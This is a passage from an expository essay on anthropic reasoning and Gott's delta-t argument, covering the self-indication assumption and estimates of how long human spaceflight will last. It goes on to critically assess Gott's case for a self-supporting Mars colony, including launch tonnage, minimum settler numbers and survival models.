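*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* proposes a solution to the problem of choosing a reference class. Suppose Alice knows she was born in Wales but knows nothing about countries' populations. If her reference class is everyone in Wales and the United States, her birth is evidence that Wales has a large share of their combined population. If she widens the class to the United Kingdom and North America, her birth is evidence that Wales has a large share of that larger population. These conclusions don't conflict, because they concern different proportions. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman infer that the choice of class is harmless as long as the class is large enough for the question, though they support this with intuitive arguments and leave the formal theory for later. Their proposal doesn't settle Gott's question about machines, because to learn anything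 about machines' future numbers from being human, you would still have to regard yourself as representative of a class that includes them.

### The self-indication assumption

Both arguments take your existence as given and use its timing as evidence. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. In Bostrom's example, the odds start at 19 to 1 in favour of the larger of two possible population totals. That total is a thousand times the smaller one, so your existence raises the odds to 19,000 to 1. Your birth rank then divides the odds by a thousand, which returns the smaller total to its initial probability of 5%.

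The philosopher Dennis Dieks first made this argument in 1992, and Olum defends it with a thought experiment. A researcher tosses a coin, then puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. If she draws them at random from a large pool, the fact that you were chosen favours tails by 100 to 1, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes the odds even again. If she had instead promised you a room however the coin landed, being in one of the first ten would make heads 99% likely. Olum thinks our situation resembles the random draw, because everyone chosen in the draw can reason in the same way, whereas the researcher can't promise rooms to all thousand people when heads leaves space for only ten.

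He also objects that the doomsday argument would give people absurd powers. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would damage the Earth without killing everyone. We resolve to colonize space on a huge scale only if it explodes. An explosion would then place us among the earliest of a vast number of people, so the argument implies that the star probably won't explode. The same reasoning would apply even if the star had already exploded but its light had not yet reached us.

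In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković reply that Olum's remedy also has absurd consequences. They imagine physicists with two equally good theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother with the experiment that would decide between the theories, because the one with more observers is already a trillion times as likely.

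Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories were equally likely beforehand. He suggests that they may not be, since a theory might deserve less credence the larger the universe it proposes. Bostrom and Ćirković therefore change the example so that both universes are the same size and differ only in how densely observers fill them. The philosopher bets on the crowded universe, loses, and bets again at the same odds, still giving the other theory only one chance in a million.

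Bostrom and Ćirković reject the doomsday argument too. On Bostrom's theory, your reference class can vary with what you know at a given moment, and the argument works only for some choices of class. Bradley Monton tried to show that a doomsday argument needs no knowledge of birth rank. If he were right, the argument could offset the self-indication assumption even in the philosopher's case. Bradley (2005) argues in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank* that Monton failed.

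The self-indication assumption weakens Gott's estimate more than Leslie's. Under it, Leslie's readers return to their own priors, while Gott's are left with only the Jeffreys prior. If the number of observers is proportional to how long humanity lasts, the assumption weights each possible duration by its length, which makes the total probability infinite. Olum notes that Gott has suggested capping the prior at 10^5,000,000 years. With that cap, the chance that humanity ends within 7.8 million years falls from 97.5% to about 1 in 3 million. That figure is not credible, because it depends almost entirely on where the cap is set.

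Gott agrees that humanity, because it exists now, will probably outlast the median intelligent species. But he thinks a prior based on studying our own species already reflects this, so taking account of when we live should make us more pessimistic, as Carter and Leslie hold. His argument is plausible if the prior is a guess at how successful a species like ours tends to be, but less plausible if it is based on particular dangers, since the chance of an asteroid strike doesn't depend on how many people would have lived if the asteroid had missed.

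Olum prefers to estimate the dangers directly, and he expects the resulting distribution of survival times to have two peaks. People may die out or lose their technology fairly soon. If they don't, he thinks they will probably colonize the Galaxy and survive for a very long time.

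## The estimate for human spaceflight and the case for a Mars colony

Olum's second possibility, that humanity colonizes the Galaxy, depends on people flying in space until they can live there, and Gott doubts that they will. When his paper appeared in May 1993, 32 years had passed since Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. Dividing and multiplying 32 by 39 gives a 95% chance that human spaceflight will last between 10 months and 1,248 years more. In his 1997 article, Gott explains that the 1,248 years exclude any breaks in spaceflight.

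Even this upper limit is less than a quarter of Gott's lower limit for the species, 5,100 years. He therefore expects spaceflight to end long before humanity does, which would strand people on Earth.

Spaceflight passed its lower limit in March 1994. It is now about 65 and a half years old, so in December 2026 the formula gives it between 1.7 and 2,560 more years. Its survival so far does little to confirm the forecast. In 1993 the chance that it would last until today was

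32.1 / (32.1 + 33.5) ≈ 0.49

which is close to a coin toss.

| Year of estimate | Age of human spaceflight | 95% interval for its future | Even chance of ending by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 32 | 10 months to 1,248 years | 2025 |
| 1998 | 37 | 11 months to 1,443 years | 2035 |
| 2006 | 45 | 14 months to 1,755 years | 2051 |
| 2026 | 65.6 | 20 months to 2,560 years | 2092 |

The date in the last column moves back two years for every year that people keep flying.

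### The case for hurrying

Gott's argument for colonizing space has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A species that lives on one planet faces the dangers that have ended other species there.
2. A self-supporting colony, meaning a settlement off Earth that could survive and grow if supplies from Earth stopped, would spread that risk.
3. Human spaceflight may stop before anyone founds such a colony.
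4. People should therefore found one while they still can.

The delta-t argument supports only the third premise, which Gott also supports with historical examples. The Egyptians stopped building pyramids, and China ended the voyages of exploration that had taken Zheng He's fleets as far as Africa. In 1969 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun planned to have astronauts on Mars by 1982, and in 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed 2019. Gott recalls people in the 1960s suggesting that a Moon landing should wait until the 1990s, when it would be easier. By the 1990s it had become harder because governments were willing to spend less.

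A reader of Centauri Dreams' *Odds on the Human Future* (2007) objected to the Chinese example. The reader argued that China stopped exploring because it was rich and had little need to go abroad, while Europeans kept sailing because they wanted what China had. A planet has many cultures, and only one has to keep exploring. This is a good reply to the fear that one government will cut its budget, but it doesn't address a worldwide collapse of civilization, which Gott also has in mind.

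Gott wants the colony to be self-supporting because he expects the funding to run out. He thinks colonists who could feed themselves would vote to carry on without help from Earth. For the same reason, he would leave the first astronauts on Mars instead of bringing them home.

In his 2007 paper, Gott set a target of 45 years for colonizing Mars. Spaceflight was then 45 years old, so it had an even chance of lasting at least another 45, until about 2051. The same reasoning today would give 2092. The even chance that spaceflight will end sooner is a reason to start early, but the formula doesn't make 2051 or any other year a deadline.

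He also estimated a 50% chance that people will settle a second planet. You were born on the first planet to have humans born on it, which he compares to boarding tram number 1 in Jeffreys's puzzle. The chance that there are at least N trams is then 1/N, which is one half for N = 2. But this formula treats the number of planets as continuous. For whole numbers, the same prior and likelihood give each total n a probability proportional to 1/n², and the chance of a second planet is

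1 − 6/π² ≈ 0.39

A larger problem is that the likelihood of 1/n assumes you were equally likely to be born on each planet, as if all of them had the same number of births. If Mars had eight million people and Earth eight billion, about 99.9% of people would live on Earth. Being born on Earth would then be almost no evidence against a Mars colony, so the tram calculation gives little support to Gott's view that the goal is realistic.

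### Crewed flight and Mars plans in 2026

Crewed spaceflight is busier than it was when Gott wrote. According to ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base* (2026), four astronauts flew around the Moon in April on Artemis II, the first crewed lunar trip in more than half a century. NASA is racing China to the Moon and plans to practise docking with lunar landers in Earth orbit in summer 2027 and to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028.

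Spaceflight also depends less on governments than it used to. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of stock, reports that the company launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit in each year since 2023. Most of its revenue comes from launches and satellite internet. That business could keep rockets flying if governments stopped paying for astronauts, but the rockets might not carry people.

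A Mars colony is still some way off. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had spoken of sending five uncrewed Starship rockets to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028. *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) reports that in February he gave priority to a city on the Moon, because rockets can leave for the Moon every 10 days but for Mars only every 26 months. He expected to start on a Mars city in about five to seven years and said it would take more than 20. @Wicho (2026) noted in *SpaceX anuncia la primera (e inverosímil) misión tripulada* that in May SpaceX announced a crewed flight past Mars and back without giving a date. In October, Jones (2026) reported in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that Starship had reached orbit but still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could fly full missions to the Moon or Mars.

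Musk's 20 years would end in 2046, only five years before Gott's target, and Musk's earlier dates have slipped. Gott would also disagree with Musk's order. Gilster (2012), in *Space Exploration*, describes Gott's plan as skipping the Moon, which is too hostile to colonize, and going directly to Mars, which has water, an atmosphere and more gravity.

### Eight settlers and 501 tons

Gott tried to show that a colony would need no more launches than NASA had already managed. He assumed that the 45 years after 2006 would bring no more money or tonnage than the 45 years before, and counted only NASA's largest rockets:

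- 13 Saturn V rockets at 127 tons each: 1,651 tons
- 115 Space Shuttles at 77 tons each: 8,855 tons
- total to low Earth orbit: 10,506 tons

The engineer Robert Zubrin calculated that 140 tons in low orbit can deliver 28.6 tons to the surface of Mars. At that rate, 10,506 tons in orbit could deliver 2,146 tons.

Gott based the colony's needs on the physicist Gerard O'Neill's estimate that a closed settlement in space takes 50 tons per person. Eight settlers would need 400 tons, and two crew transports and two emergency return vehicles would bring the total to 501 tons. Gott calculated that 68 launches of the Ares V, a rocket that NASA was then planning but never built, would deliver 1,808 tons.

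Gott doesn't say what makes up the 77 tons he counts per Shuttle flight. It can't be cargo, because a Shuttle could carry only about 27 tons to low orbit. The figure is close to the empty weight of the orbiter, the winged craft that returned to Earth after each flight. Counting the orbiter is a fair way to measure lifting power, since a rocket without one could have carried cargo instead, but it greatly overstates what NASA delivered to orbit. At 27 tons per flight, the total drops to 4,756 tons in orbit and about 970 tons on Mars. The Mars total is still nearly twice what Gott needs, down from more than four times in his own estimate.

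The number of settlers matters much more. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, compares the working time needed to survive on Mars with the time the settlers have. Larger groups do better because people can share equipment, and Salotti arrives at a minimum of 110. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) simulates individual colonists over 28 years and finds that 22 are enough to start a colony. It counts a colony as successful if the population stays at 10 or more, or quickly recovers to that level, and it assumes plentiful resources. It therefore tests whether a small crew can keep an outpost running, which is much easier than surviving without Earth.

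In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, Gottlieb cites the astronomer Chris Impey's far higher estimate of about 5,000 people for long-term survival. *Mars Colonization* also cites this figure and predicts that a colony would need decades after the first mission to reach it.

| Founding population | Estimate | Supplies at 50 tons per person |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Gott | 400 tons |
| 22 | *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* | 1,100 tons |
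| 110 | Salotti | 5,500 tons |
| 5,000 | Impey | 250,000 tons |

Gott's 2,146 tons would supply 22 people but not 110, and Impey's 5,000 would need more than a hundred times as much.

Gott would answer that the settlers can have children. If each couple has four, the colony doubles every generation, so eight people become about 8,000 in 300 years and 8 million in 600. The settlers could bring frozen eggs and sperm for genetic diversity. But at that rate the colony takes about 110 years to reach 110 people and 280 years to reach 5,000. If it needed supplies from Earth until then, spaceflight would have to last that long. Gott's own formula, applied to spaceflight's present age, puts the chance of that at about 37% for 110 years and 19% for 280 years.

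His budget also leaves out most of what would make a colony independent. The Space Review's *Diversifying our planetary portfolio*, a reply to Gott, argues that the colonists would have to shrink worldwide industries into something a few people could run and repair. O'Neill's 50 tons cover living matter and radiation shielding, but don't obviously include a factory that makes computer chips or replacement pumps.

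Gott estimates that colonists who lived 10 metres underground and spent less than 31 hours a week on the surface would lose about six years of life on average to radiation, which he considers a worthy sacrifice. Gottlieb raises another problem, that nobody knows whether people can reproduce reliably in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. He suggests building rotating stations in orbit where women could give birth in full Earth gravity, but these would add further to the tonnage.

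### Whether a colony would double humanity's prospects

Gott says a single colony might as much as double our long-term chances of survival. In DW's *A tale of two camps and possibly two planets* (2017), he explains that we would have two chances instead of one.

A simple model shows when that is right. Suppose the populations of Earth and Mars each last m years on average, with a constant risk of dying out, and that disasters strike them independently. With two populations at risk, the first loss comes after m/2 years on average. The surviving population then lasts another m years on average, so the expected total is

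m/2 + m = 1.5m

If we use Gott's figure of 2 million years for the lifespan of an average mammal species, the colony adds a million years, which is a 50% gain rather than a doubling.

The chance of surviving to a given date can come closer to doubling. If each population has a chance p of lasting that long, the chance that at least one does is 2p − p². A 10% chance becomes 19%, but a 50% chance becomes only 75%. Gott's claim is therefore roughly right for dates that either population alone would probably not reach.

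All of this assumes that Mars is as safe as Earth and that no single danger threatens both. If half of each population's risk comes from dangers that would kill both at once, the expected total falls from 1.5m to 1.33m. If the dangers are independent but a Mars colony lasts only a tenth as long as Earth's population on average, the gain is less than 1%. A colony where everyone depends on machines for air could easily be that fragile. Gottlieb gives a colony a 30% chance of success, which he calls conservative, but he doesn't derive the figure.

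Resettlement works in the other direction. Gott suggests that colonists might return to Earth after a catastrophe and repopulate it. If the survivors on either planet take r years on average to resettle the other, the expected total becomes

1.5m + m²/(2r)

When r equals m, this is exactly 2m, the doubling that Gott suggests. When r is a tenth of m, it is 6.5m. Most of the potential benefit of a second planet therefore comes from being able to travel between the two. But Gott forecasts that spaceflight will last at most a few thousand years. In this model, a million years pass on average before one of the planets loses its people, so the survivors would probably have to invent spaceflight again.

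### Objections to colonizing for safety

Gott accepts that you can't use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. Spaceflight may be similar. Only people who can fly in space but have no colony have reason to ask whether to establish one before spaceflight ends. Suppose they establish one after a century of spaceflight and go on flying for 10,000 years. Everyone who asks the question will have done so in the first 1% of spaceflight's history, and Gott's formula will have misled most of them.

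Gott could correctly reply that the date of his paper had nothing to do with Gagarin's flight, and that people can ask at any point in the history of spaceflight how long it will last. But he also knew in 1993 that nobody had settled another planet, which you would expect early in a long history of spaceflight or at any point in a short one.

Even if spaceflight will end soon, a colony may be impossible or a poor use of money. The Space Review calls species survival a strong argument for colonizing space eventually, but a questionable one for likely near-term missions, which would set up small outposts dependent on Earth. Bradley Monton, in a comment quoted by Centauri Dreams, agrees with Gott that self-sufficient colonies should be a major priority, alongside what he calls the obvious things to do, such as controlling loose nuclear weapons and preventing pandemics. He doesn't say which should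 be funded first. Gott thinks colonization is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but he doesn't compare it with what the same sum could do on Earth.

The philosopher Ian Stoner, to whom Gottlieb is responding, thinks that Earth offers better options. He opposes colonizing Mars because it would damage an object of scientific interest, and he argues that a colony would protect against only a narrow range of dangers. It would not survive a nearby supernova, and colonists would bring the human habits of war and environmental destruction with them. Asteroids could be a reason to go, but Stoner attributes the dinosaurs' extinction to a lack of protection from the cold rather than the lack of a space programme. He prefers finding and deflecting asteroids, along with seed banks and better ways of preserving knowledge.

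Gottlieb replies that a nuclear war on Earth need not spread to Mars, and that distance would also protect colonists from a pandemic. Asteroid deflection would protect people only from asteroid impacts. He thinks the real alternative to a colony is a huge set of bunkers stocked for thousands of years, and he cites doubts about how well they would work.

Gottlieb is right about war and pandemics, but his comparison is unfair to refuges. A refuge needs to last only until people can live outside again, and after most catastrophes Earth would still have breathable air and normal gravity, which Mars lacks. A colony does have one advantage over a refuge, because its people would live there permanently and have their own reasons to maintain it, whereas a government could close an unused bunker as easily as it could end a space programme.

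Gott's more general answer, which Gilster quotes, is that whatever finally causes our extinction will be something we have never experienced, so we may not know how to spend money on Earth to prevent it. He compares a colony to copies of Sophocles' plays kept away from the library at Alexandria. Only seven of the 120 plays survive. The comparison supports keeping people in several places, but some of those places could be on Earth. Humanity would need a colony elsewhere to survive a danger that made the whole planet uninhabitable.

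Another objection is that Gott's reasoning seems to predict failure. He gives humanity only about one chance in a billion of colonizing the whole Galaxy, yet he recommends colonizing Mars partly because colonies can found other colonies. If each colony founded two more, people would eventually fill the Galaxy. Centauri Dreams quotes the journalist John Tierney, who suggests that a typical civilization might work out that it is doomed unless it colonizes other planets, and die out anyway.

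Gott replies that people can still found a few colonies, even if they will probably never fill the Galaxy. This is consistent with his argument, because a few colonies would not make the people alive today unusually early among all humans. But the delta-t argument doesn't show that colonies would help humans survive longer. Gott warns that people stranded on Earth will probably die out within 7.8 million years. He calculated that limit from the age of the species alone, so it is the same whether they stay or leave.
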